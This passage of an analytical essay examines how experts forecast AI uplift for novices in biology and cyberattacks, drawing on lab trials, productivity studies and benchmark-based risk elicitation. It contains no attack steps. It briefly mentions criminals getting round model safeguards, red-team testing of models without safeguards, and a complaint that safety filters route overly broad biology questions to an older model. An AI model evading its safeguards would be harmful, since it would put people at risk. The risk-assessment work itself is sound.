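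Based on expert consultation and pilot tests, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, far more than actually did. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial produced too few successes, the researchers ran a post-hoc analysis that pooled evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. Because they chose this analysis after the trial had fallen short, it deserves less trust than the result they had committed to in advance. Other results also suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On the one task where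 success was common, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The trial provides much stronger evidence about the success rate than about the difference between the groups. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been less than half a per cent. The forecasts for the AI group were too high, and bad luck in a small trial can't explain the gap.

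The panel's median forecast of 12% for the internet-only group, however, may have been right. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The virologists' forecast of 30% was too high.

### How experts can be too low and too high

The two errors don't conflict, because capability and uplift are separate judgments. A model can answer difficult written questions sooner than experts expect and still help beginners less than those experts predict.

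Even on a written test, users don't always get the full benefit of a model's ability. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with help from language models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have used weaker models than the top scorers, so the gap may overstate the loss. But they did worse than a model alone on questions where they could, in principle, have copied its answers.

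In the first survey, experts seem to have expected less to be lost between test scores and practical help. Their median risk estimate was 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a live virus. The difference is too small to matter, which is odd because the second condition is a huge, demonstrated increase in what untrained people can do, while the first is only a test score. Medians from separate questions may not reflect any one respondent's opinion, but many respondents must have assumed that the score implied a good deal of practical help.

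Both errors could come from the same mistaken belief that the test is as hard for a model as for a virologist. An expert who believes this would expect success to be far off, and would expect any model that succeeds to be skilled enough to guide a beginner very well. If the test is in fact easier for models than for people, they will pass it sooner than the expert expects, and passing will be weaker evidence that they can help a beginner. This is a conjecture, because nobody asked the same experts for both forecasts and their view of the test. But it would explain two opposite errors without assuming that experts are generally pessimistic or enthusiastic about AI.

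### Wrong answers or unskilled hands

The trial gives some idea of what went wrong when novices used the models to complete tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to notice incorrect advice or to know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique conveys more than reading about it. People who exchanged more text with the models did no better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that using AI more doesn't help, since those who were struggling may have asked more often.

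But the models were also often wrong. On a task where participants had to choose the right materials, the AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group and was correct about as often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who report the analysis in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, take this as evidence that tacit knowledge (skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words) was not the only barrier.

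This complicates the contrast between underrated capability and overrated uplift, because a model can match top virologists on a troubleshooting test and still give bad advice about a job the test doesn't cover. Experts overrated the model's capability for that job too. Hallucination, the flaw experts complain about most, also hurt the AI group's results in the trial. An expert who lowered their forecast for that group because chatbots invent things would have been more accurate than the median forecaster.

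Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely on it too heavily and may create a false sense of security. One result of the trial supports their argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. However, the low success rate on the full sequence shows that something about it was very hard for beginners, and the trial can't determine precisely how much of the failure was due to bad advice and how much to clumsy execution.

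For forecasting, the division between failures caused by bad advice and those caused by unsteady hands matters more than the result itself. Better models can correct bad advice within a generation or two, but they will do less about unsteady hands unless they also deliver help differently, for instance by watching through a camera and commenting as the person works.

### Other explanations for the errors

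Inattention to recent models is a plausible cause of the first error. TIME remarks that the respondents lacked an understanding of the rate of AI progress, and a biologist who last tried a chatbot in 2023 would not have known how close the threshold was. But inattention alone can't explain the second error, because it should have made forecasts of uplift too low. Bad experiences with chatbots can't explain it alone either. If the second panel had been thinking mainly of hallucinations and refusals, it would hardly have expected AI to more than double the success rate. Those experiences may still have lowered the forecasts, but the institute's write-up doesn't break the forecasts down by how much respondents had used the models.

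By the time of the second survey, o3's score was public, and so was the finding that experts had underestimated it. A forecaster who knew this might have overcorrected by starting from the test score and subtracting too little to account for the novice. Anchoring on a model's success in this way would have produced forecasts just like those the institute collected.

The virologists' error came mostly from overrating novices. They expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed without any AI, perhaps because people who do a job every day forget how much they once had to learn. Overrating novices explains less of the error for the panel as a whole. Chance could explain the gap between the panel's internet-only forecast and the result, and novices did better than the trial's designers expected on one task but worse on the others.

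The second error may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research by DellaVigna and Vivalt showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. Forecasters might have overestimated the benefit of a good textbook too. A survey could test this cheaply by asking for forecasts of a trial with a third group given another kind of help.

These results don't test forecasts about later models. The second panel predicted the effect of models that already existed, in a trial that had started before the institute was contacted. The panel misjudged how much those models' abilities would help users, which doesn't show whether it could predict how fast models will improve.

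### Has the 2025 result become an anchor?

Three months after the second survey, the institute told respondents the trial's result and showed them one another's forecasts. Of the original 77 respondents, 65 answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Opinions also moved closer together, but respondents saw the result and each other's forecasts at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which caused this.

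A small change in the risk estimate is reasonable. Respondents had said they would raise their estimate to a median of only 0.7%, a little more than double, if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the internet group. The risk also depends on whether anyone tries to cause an outbreak, and some of it is unrelated to novices or AI because the question included laboratory accidents.

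Forecasts of future trials moved much further. The median forecast for a repeat with newer models was 7% success for the AI group in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The same panel had earlier predicted a 27% success rate for novices using mid-2025 models. Half of the new forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, and half fell between 8% and 15% for 2030.

These forecasts are very close to the 5.2% that respondents had just been told. Anchoring could explain this, but so could sensible updating by people who had been badly wrong and had then seen the only large trial on the subject. The forecasts would be anchored if they gave the flaws of 2025 models more weight than the flaws' chance of persisting justifies. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of novices would succeed with models whose advice is as unreliable as it was in 2025, and 20% with models whose advice is sound. A 7% forecast would then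 imply a 93% chance that the unreliability persists into 2026, and an 11% forecast would imply a 64% chance that it persists into 2030.

Whether 7% was too low depends on how quickly the advice was improving. Rodriguez and colleagues compare mid-2025 models with 2026 models and show that accuracy rose. A newer model recommended the correct materials and method where an older one had got both wrong. Respondents didn't have that comparison when they answered. Their 7% looks too close to the old result if they believed that wrong advice was the main obstacle, but it is defensible if they thought the obstacle was manual skill, since even perfect advice might not help many more novices finish. The published medians don't show which they believed.

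The close agreement on 2026 also suggests that many respondents treated 5.2% as a firm starting point. That figure came from four people, and a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 13% could have produced it. A forecaster who kept this in mind would have had reason to forecast somewhat higher, especially given the signs that the AI group had got further through the work.

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial using 2026 models. A repeat of the same size might not show whether the forecasters were right. If 7% were exactly right, chance alone could produce anywhere from two to ten successes among 77 people, or 3% to 13%. A result of 11% would therefore be inconclusive, but 25% would be hard to attribute to chance.

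## Should experts use a model before they are asked?

If a panel may be judging AI by outdated chatbots, the organisers could have every expert use a current model before giving an estimate. As of autumn 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested this by randomly assigning experts to use a model or not before they judged uplift. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experts who tested models for developers, programmers who misjudged how much AI was helping them, and trials in which people using a model did worse than the model alone.

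*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. People with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after reading a short text. None of the texts changed their views significantly. Newcomers' views may change more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after an event at Harvard University, 60% of those who had known little about the subject saw AI as riskier and none saw it as less risky. All the self-described experts who changed their minds saw it as less risky. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether people were persuaded by the arguments or wanted to agree with the speakers. Still, many virologists and security specialists are newcomers to AI research, so a session with a model might change their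 views more than it would change the views of people who follow the field, though it might not make them more accurate.

### What long testing has changed

The argument for having experts use a current model first is that it replaces their memories of older ones. Even an afternoon of use would update the starting point of an expert who last used a model years ago.

Developers have given a few experts extended access to their models. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing a model as an adversary would, through an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of the public product. In most areas the model seldom gave expert-level answers, but in some it often did. Despite the model's weakness in most areas, Anthropic concluded that the added danger was probably small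 but growing fast, and could become real within two or three years.

That forecast has held up reasonably well by Anthropic's own judgment in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make known weapons. But the same company made both judgments. Its 2023 account also includes no estimates from before the testing, so we can't tell how much the 150 hours changed anyone's mind. The testers had also seen signs that larger models were more capable, and they may have learned more from that trend than from any conversation.

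The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, offers a more direct sign of change. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate the uplift from a version without safeguards on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Some of the testers had also worked with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and two of them rated the plan produced with Mythos Preview as more feasible for the same scenario.

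Two people is a small sample, and they presumably knew which model was newer. They were also rating a plan in front of them, which is easier than forecasting what a later model will do. Long testing doesn't necessarily bring experts into agreement either. In March 2025, Anthropic described its expert testers' conclusions about its latest model as mixed.

Several Mythos Preview testers independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one tester pointed out that people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. A virologist who notices the model's mistakes in virology may miss its mistakes in chemistry. Hands-on use could therefore lead the same person to underrate the model on one part of a task and overrate it on another.

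### Users can misjudge their own experience

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, which evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Before the study, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. AI increased their working time by 19%, but after the study they still believed it had cut that time by 20%.

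Using the model therefore changed the programmers' average estimate by 4 percentage points, when it should have changed by 43. They had noticed the model's flaws. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with or without AI. But they misjudged how long the same task would have taken the other way, which they could not observe.

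An expert who uses a model before making a forecast sees what the model answers, but not what a novice would have found in the same time with a search engine. The expert therefore learns more about the model's capability than about its uplift, and spending more time with the model doesn't supply the missing comparison.

Outsiders predicted the result less accurately than the programmers did. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts detailed information about the study and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists expected AI to shorten the work by 39% and the machine-learning experts by 38%. The programmers had predicted 24%. Their smaller error might be slight evidence that hands-on knowledge helps, although they also knew their own projects.

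All these errors were optimistic, so an organiser who has experts use a model to correct their pessimism may leave them too optimistic instead. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, however, because their programmers knew their large, complicated projects so well that AI had little to add. A novice facing an unfamiliar task is in nearly the opposite position.

Using a model can also raise some opinions of it and lower others. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared what people expected of AI with what they thought after developing research ideas with it. They found AI more helpful, and its output less work to refine, than they had expected, but their rating of how much it sped them up fell from 3.53 to 3.21. A survey that asked only for an overall opinion would have missed this difference. Only 19 people worked with AI, and the ratings alone can't show whether the lower speed rating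 was more accurate.

METR's follow-up shows how quickly a correct lesson can go out of date. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers in an experiment that began in August 2025. For the ten who had taken part in the original trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, the estimate was 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

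METR doesn't trust these figures. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes AI probably did speed programmers up by then, and that the raw estimates understate the effect. If so, someone who still relied on the 19% slowdown a year later would have been anchored to an outdated result, even though the experiment was good. The programmers' mistaken belief in a 20% speedup would, by luck, have been a better forecast.

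METR still asks people about their own productivity. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) calls surveys flawed but useful, and thinks their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. That is a reason to record what happens in an exposure session at the time, rather than rely on the experts' memory of it.

### Why personal use can understate a model

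*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were written or computational, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, more than a threefold increase. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The novices with AI did better than experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had comparable expert scores.

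Yet the models often did better still when nobody was helping them.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory biology questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

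On the first two tests, a novice's results would have made the model look much weaker than it was. People may have lost some points by overruling correct answers, because scores were higher when they deferred more to the models. The last row shows the opposite, with people getting more out of the models than a single direct question did. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, and 47 with one did the computing tasks.

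The participants' impressions were unreliable too. They most often said that explanations of concepts were the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. But Zhang and colleagues' text analysis, which relied partly on language models to label the responses, suggests that correcting major errors contributed more to the better scores. People with AI also showed more signs of frustration in their responses, even though they did better. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the internet group. An expert's irritation after a session, or admiration for the model's clear explanations, is therefore weak evidence of how useful the model was.

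The right measure of uplift among today's novices is the score of people using the model, including the effects of their clumsy use of it. Experts forecasting uplift in 2028 also have to consider how much of the gap will have closed by then.

Sometimes a product's safeguards hide the model's ability. Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 sends requests that its filters identify as cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model on such work, while the related Mythos 5 scores far ahead on tests of attack skills. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions triggers the same switch. An expert who gets an answer rather than a refusal may not realize that safeguards have intervened, and may mistake the older model's abilities for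 those of the newest one.

A 2024 RAND study illustrates how the choice of model version limits what anyone can conclude. RAND had teams of researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack, and experts scored the plans. Every team had the internet, and some, chosen at random, also had a language model. These were public models from the summer of 2023, and they refused some requests. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than plans made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

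OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. It involved 50 people with doctoral-level expertise in biology and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant.

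RAND's design could show whether the products of the time, as supplied, helped a planner. A result near zero could mean that the models lacked useful knowledge or that refusals kept it from the planner. OpenAI's design came closer to isolating what the model's knowledge would add, so it revealed less about the public product. The gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure the effect of refusals, because the tasks, participants and scoring also differed. Even RAND's controlled study couldn't support the conclusion that a model had no dangerous knowledge, so an expert couldn't safely draw it from a public chatbot's refusals in 2023.

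### What five prompts can show

Even with the right version and good questions, an expert has to infer an error rate from a limited number of answers. Suppose that a model gets 20% of the questions in some field wrong. The chance of five right answers in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so an expert who tries five prompts has a 67% chance of seeing at least one error. If the true error rate is *p* and the expert tries *n* independent prompts, the observed rate has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of

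√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* at 20%, that is about 18 percentage points for five prompts and 6 for fifty.

In a panel of 30 experts who each try five prompts, about ten would see no errors, twelve would see one, and eight would see two or more. Ten people would join the discussion believing that the model is reliable, and eight believing that it is wrong at least 40% of the time. They would probably attribute the disagreement to their specialisms or the way they wrote their prompts, although chance alone could explain it. The panel could estimate the error rate much more precisely by pooling its 150 answers, which would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, lower than any one expert could achieve with fifty.

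Comparing models is even harder. If a new model has an error rate of 10%, its predecessor has one of 20%, and an expert gives each five separate prompts, the new model will make fewer errors only 49% of the time. The two will tie 34% of the time, and the new model will look worse 17% of the time. Even a careful expert may therefore report that the latest version "seems about the same" when its error rate has halved.

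These figures assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the relevant tasks. A model tends to get questions about one narrow topic all right or all wrong, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated ones. And if the expert picks questions because the model is likely to fail them, asking more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias.

### Choices for an exposure session

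Sampling error and the difficulty of judging one's own experience are both reasons to give experts a structured session rather than just telling them to try a chatbot. But every choice in the session's design can introduce bias.

The organisers should normally use the strongest model they can get, because it is the closest to the future models in question. They should also check which model produced each answer. But a top-tier model will make uplift look too high if the survey asks about people who will use whatever model is free. A model can also change during the survey, so the first and last experts on a panel may judge different systems. Using fixed, recorded versions would prevent this, and is one of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected from people who run uplift trials.

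Whether experts should use a model with its safeguards on depends on the question they will be asked. If the question is about capability, vetted experts need authorised access to the model with safeguards off, because refusals would otherwise look like a lack of knowledge. If it is about the product the public will get, they should use the model with its safeguards on, since experts who see only the unrestricted version may overestimate what ordinary users can obtain. Giving both versions the same harmless but often refused request would show experts the difference. Authorised access also lets the developer decide who gets it, and the developer could favour testers it expects to be sympathetic.

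A half-day session is enough to replace an outdated impression of a model, but the organisers shouldn't describe the result as the model's limit. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, finding a model's true abilities takes more than 100 hours, which no survey can ask for. On most tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of novices with AI kept rising as they worked, so a short session will tend to understate what people could achieve with more time. However, Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect in the first 30 to 50 hours with the main programming tool in their study, and long sessions attract people who already like AI.

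Help with prompting reduces failures caused by vague questions. But it also shows experts what a skilled user gets, which may be far more than a novice would get, and a helper employed by the developer might steer them towards the model's strengths. To account for this, the organisers can record the model's answer to the expert's own wording, then its answer after help. The difference between the two answers is useful evidence for a forecast about novices.

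The choice of tasks probably matters most. Many experts have a favourite trick question, and people tend to read too much into a single failure on an easy task. Drawing tasks at random from a list written in advance, which covers the stages and difficulty levels of the work, gives a meaningful failure rate. That rate can still mislead if the list leaves out manual skills or includes published questions that were in the model's training data. Experts could still ask their trick questions, as long as the results are kept out of the main count. Unpredictable failures on those questions reveal a real weakness but don't show how often it will matter.

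A written tally of the model's answers keeps experts from judging the whole session by one spectacular failure. It should separate right answers, false statements, shallow answers and refusals. In a tally, a trivial slip counts as much as an error that would ruin the attempt, so the experts should also mark how serious each error is. Someone from the relevant field should check any answers outside the expert's own field.

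Trying the same tasks on an older model and a newer one gives experts some idea of the rate of improvement, which they can't get from one model however long they use it. The organisers should hide which model is which until the marking is over. Comparing only two models can mislead, especially if the organisers pick a pair with an impressive gap. In Anthropic's trials of a written virology task, groups of ten biologists averaged 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, though the Opus 4.6 group had fewer days to finish. With Mythos Preview the average fell to 4.3. Someone who saw only the first two results might have concluded that progress had stopped, while someone who saw only the last two might have expected rapid progress. It is better to compare at least three generations when time allows.

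Finally, experts should give private estimates before and after the session, so that organisers can tell what it changed. Some experts may be reluctant to abandon a number they have written down, while others may change theirs because they think the organisers expect them to. Asking for reasons with the second estimate, and saying that no change is an acceptable answer, should reduce both pressures but not remove them.

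All of this fits into a long half-day. At five minutes an answer, an expert could mark 25 tasks for each of two models in a little over four hours. Thirty experts would produce 750 marked answers per model, so a 20% error rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if the tasks are independent. Marking prepared answers would take less time than live conversation, but the experts would learn less about how a user's questions affect the result.

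### A three-arm experiment

Organisers could test whether such a session is worthwhile by randomly dividing experts into three groups. The first would not use a model, the second would use a current model freely for half a day, and the third would spend the same time in a structured session with the same model. Everyone would receive the same written summary of how models had scored over time, so that differences between the groups came from using a model rather than from reading about models. The organisers should balance the groups for specialism and previous use of AI.

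All the experts would then forecast the results of a later trial that used a model released after the sessions. This would test whether using a model helps experts predict the effects of later ones. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers a template.

Each expert would forecast the success rates with and without AI, and the organisers would score the rates and the uplift separately. Suppose an expert forecasts 10% without AI and 25% with it, and the results are 7% and 15%. The expert's forecasts were too high by 3 and 10 percentage points, so the forecast uplift was too high by 7. Someone who forecast 30% and 38% would be far off on both rates but exactly right on uplift. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial made a milder version of this error.

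A single trial would be a weak test. If free use only made experts more optimistic, the group given it would forecast more accurately whenever the trial found large uplift, even if they understood nothing better. Using forecasts for several tasks, and preferably for trials in several fields, would reduce the effect of luck.

The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough experts. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on structured ways of working with AI, found a small, statistically insignificant change in people's beliefs about productivity. It would have needed 307 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. To detect a larger difference of half a standard deviation, the exposure experiment would need about 63 experts in each of its three groups, or 190 in all. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the laboratory trial had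 47 biosecurity and virology experts. An experiment that split that many experts into three groups could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

The organisers could use a smaller panel if they also asked the experts for estimates before the sessions. If the earlier and later estimates had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones would cut the number of experts needed to about 23 per group, or 70 in total. The organisers must collect the earlier estimates before the experts have any contact with the model. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* first measured beliefs after participants had completed a task, so it had no baseline unaffected by the task.

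The group without exposure won't be entirely unexposed, because its members can use a chatbot at home. People who run uplift trials told Paskov and colleagues about similar problems with control groups. Holding all the sessions and collecting all the forecasts on one day would limit the problem, and asking members about their recent use would show how large it was.

The structured group would also let researchers test for anchoring without a separate experiment. Because its members get randomly drawn tasks, some will see more errors than others by chance. Once everyone has seen the pooled tally, an expert's own count adds almost no information about the model. If those who saw more errors still forecast lower uplift, they are giving too much weight to the errors they saw themselves.

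The experts should also estimate the current model's error rate and the chance that each of its main flaws will persist in its successor. If the structured group judged the current error rate better than the others but forecast the later trial no better, using the model would have corrected their view of it but left them as unsure as before about the next one. More time with the model would then not help, and organisers would do better to state in the question what the future model can do.

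## Wording the questions so that the answers concern the future model

How much an expert has to guess about a future model depends partly on how the survey describes it.

### Three ways to describe a future model

A survey might ask experts how many novices would succeed at a task with AI. It could describe the AI as "AI in 2028", "a model that passes this test", or "a model that raised success by 10 percentage points in a trial". The last two descriptions make the question conditional, which means that experts are told what the future model can do and give an estimate based on that.

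A question about "AI in 2028" combines a forecast of AI progress with a judgment of uplift. Suppose two experts both answer that 20% of novices would succeed with AI in 2028. One thinks there is an even chance of a strong model by then, and expects 30% of novices to succeed with it and 10% without it. The other is sure the strong model will exist but expects only 20% to succeed with it. If the model arrives in 2027, the first expert should move to 30% and the second should stay at 20%, but nobody could have predicted this from their answers. This wording also leaves the most room for the flaws of current models to influence the answer, because nothing in the question conflicts with an expert's memory of the chatbot she used last week.

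When a question is about "a model that passes this test", the expert doesn't have to forecast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's first panel was years off in predicting when AI would pass the virology test, and a similar error would be hidden in any answer about "AI in 2028". Experts can still infer more from a condition than it states, as they may have done when the virology condition set an early date, so it is safer to leave the date out.

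The expert still has to judge how much practical help a test score implies, which depends on how well the test represents the task. Jackson and colleagues point out that test designers want results they can reproduce under simplified conditions, while risk estimates concern adaptive opponents and many connected steps. They think the heavy use of expert judgment partly makes up for tests that don't measure what matters.

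*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used a hypothetical trial result instead. The report supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a difficult laboratory task by 10 percentage points, and that it helps produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Righetti estimated that under these conditions the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates of the six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

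A trial result already includes the effect of the model's flaws, since a hallucination that misled participants would have lowered their success rate. But the result also tells forecasters the uplift on that task, so this wording suits questions about overall risk, or about whether the result would hold for other people and tasks. The organisers should also say whether the 10 points are the observed result or the true effect, because in a trial as small as Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, much of an observed difference could be due to chance.

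Organisers who need a forecast for a particular year can combine the parts afterwards. If there is a 70% chance that a model passes the test by 2028, and 30% of novices would succeed if one does and 12% if none does, the forecast is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 12%, or 24.6%. Specialists in the task can estimate the success rates, and people who follow AI progress can estimate the chance that a model passes.

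### Estimates tied to puzzles of rising difficulty

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the test-based wording on one step of a cyberattack. They asked experts how likely a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company's systems was to develop and deploy malware there. To describe the AI model, they used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each of five puzzles, the experts estimated the group's chance of success "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

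The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. They also told the experts to assume that the group had access to the model's abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by having its own copy. Experts who followed this one-sentence instruction had no reason to lower their estimates to account for chatbots refusing such requests, one of the main flaws of current models.

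The panel was very small. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, and the organisers dropped two others who had misread the question. That left five people for the three hardest puzzles, working in two separate groups under the IDEA protocol. The table shows each group's average, calculated from the individual second estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

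| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The second range reflects a disagreement between two groups. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help with real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well for such work.

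The groups therefore disagreed about whether the test represents the task. If the questions had said "AI in 2028", the same disagreement could have been mistaken for optimism or pessimism about AI progress. The group averages make each position look more independently supported than it was, because three people in one group and two in the other had been talking to one another for most of the session. One member of Group B wrote at the last puzzle that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about realism and less about difficulty.

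Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The rising figures in the table are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the experts were responding to what the model could do. Giving each expert the puzzles in a different random order would help reduce the pressure to raise estimates.

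Participants also asked whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, how many attempts it had, how strong the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. The question didn't specify any of this, so they made different assumptions. Some pointed out that a puzzle can take people hours because it is tedious, so the time people need is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. A better condition would be something like "solves at least nine in ten puzzles of this type, on the first attempt, without human help".

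### How soon the condition came true

When the study came out in March 2025, its reference models could reliably solve most puzzles that had taken people up to about half an hour, and very few harder ones. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a year later, in Cybench's public results, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 82% of the puzzles and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93%. Only four of the 40 puzzles had taken people longer than the hardest one the experts considered, so the best models had come close to the top of the scale within about a year, though these totals don't show whether either model solved that puzzle.

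The main advantage of a conditional question is that its answers don't go out of date as models improve. An estimate for "AI in 2028" made in early 2025 would have needed revising, whereas the answers tied to Cybench still mean what they meant then. In their later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues want to build such links between scores and risk so that future assessments need less new work from experts.

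However, scores are already close to the top of the scale, and a model that solves every puzzle with ease gets the same estimate as one that barely manages it. Organisers should therefore include conditions far beyond current scores, even if these seem fanciful. The groups also still disagreed at the top of the scale. Whether a near-perfect model gives criminals a 38% or a 72% chance depends on what happens outside the benchmark, which a higher score doesn't measure.

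### From one step to a whole attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios. For each, Barrett and colleagues wanted to know how AI would change every factor in the risk, from the number of attackers to the damage. They described the AI by the hardest task it could complete in Cybench or BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software.

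A human panel assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, using the same IDEA protocol, a form of the Delphi method. Of the 43 people approached, nine took part. Each expert faced 50 questions, one for each combination of ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, and had to give a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons for each. One expert gave a figure only a third as high as the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Such slips are more likely in very long questionnaires, and conditional questions quickly add length.

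Barrett and colleagues also had no suitable benchmark for some steps, such as deceiving employees, so they tied those steps to the same two benchmarks. An expert then has to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill with code, which invites the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux described. Jackson and colleagues expect a model's abilities at different steps of an attack to be highly correlated, so the inference has some value. But a question about deception should use a test of persuasion if one exists.

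### Do simulated experts escape the anchor?

For the other eight scenarios, Barrett and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate experts by answering the questions in five invented roles, and a human specialist checked the figures for implausible values. A simulated expert has had no frustrating experiences with chatbots and doesn't remember its answers to last year's survey. But the underlying model learned from text by people who have had such experiences, and most of that text describes older models.

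When human and simulated experts answered the same questions, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

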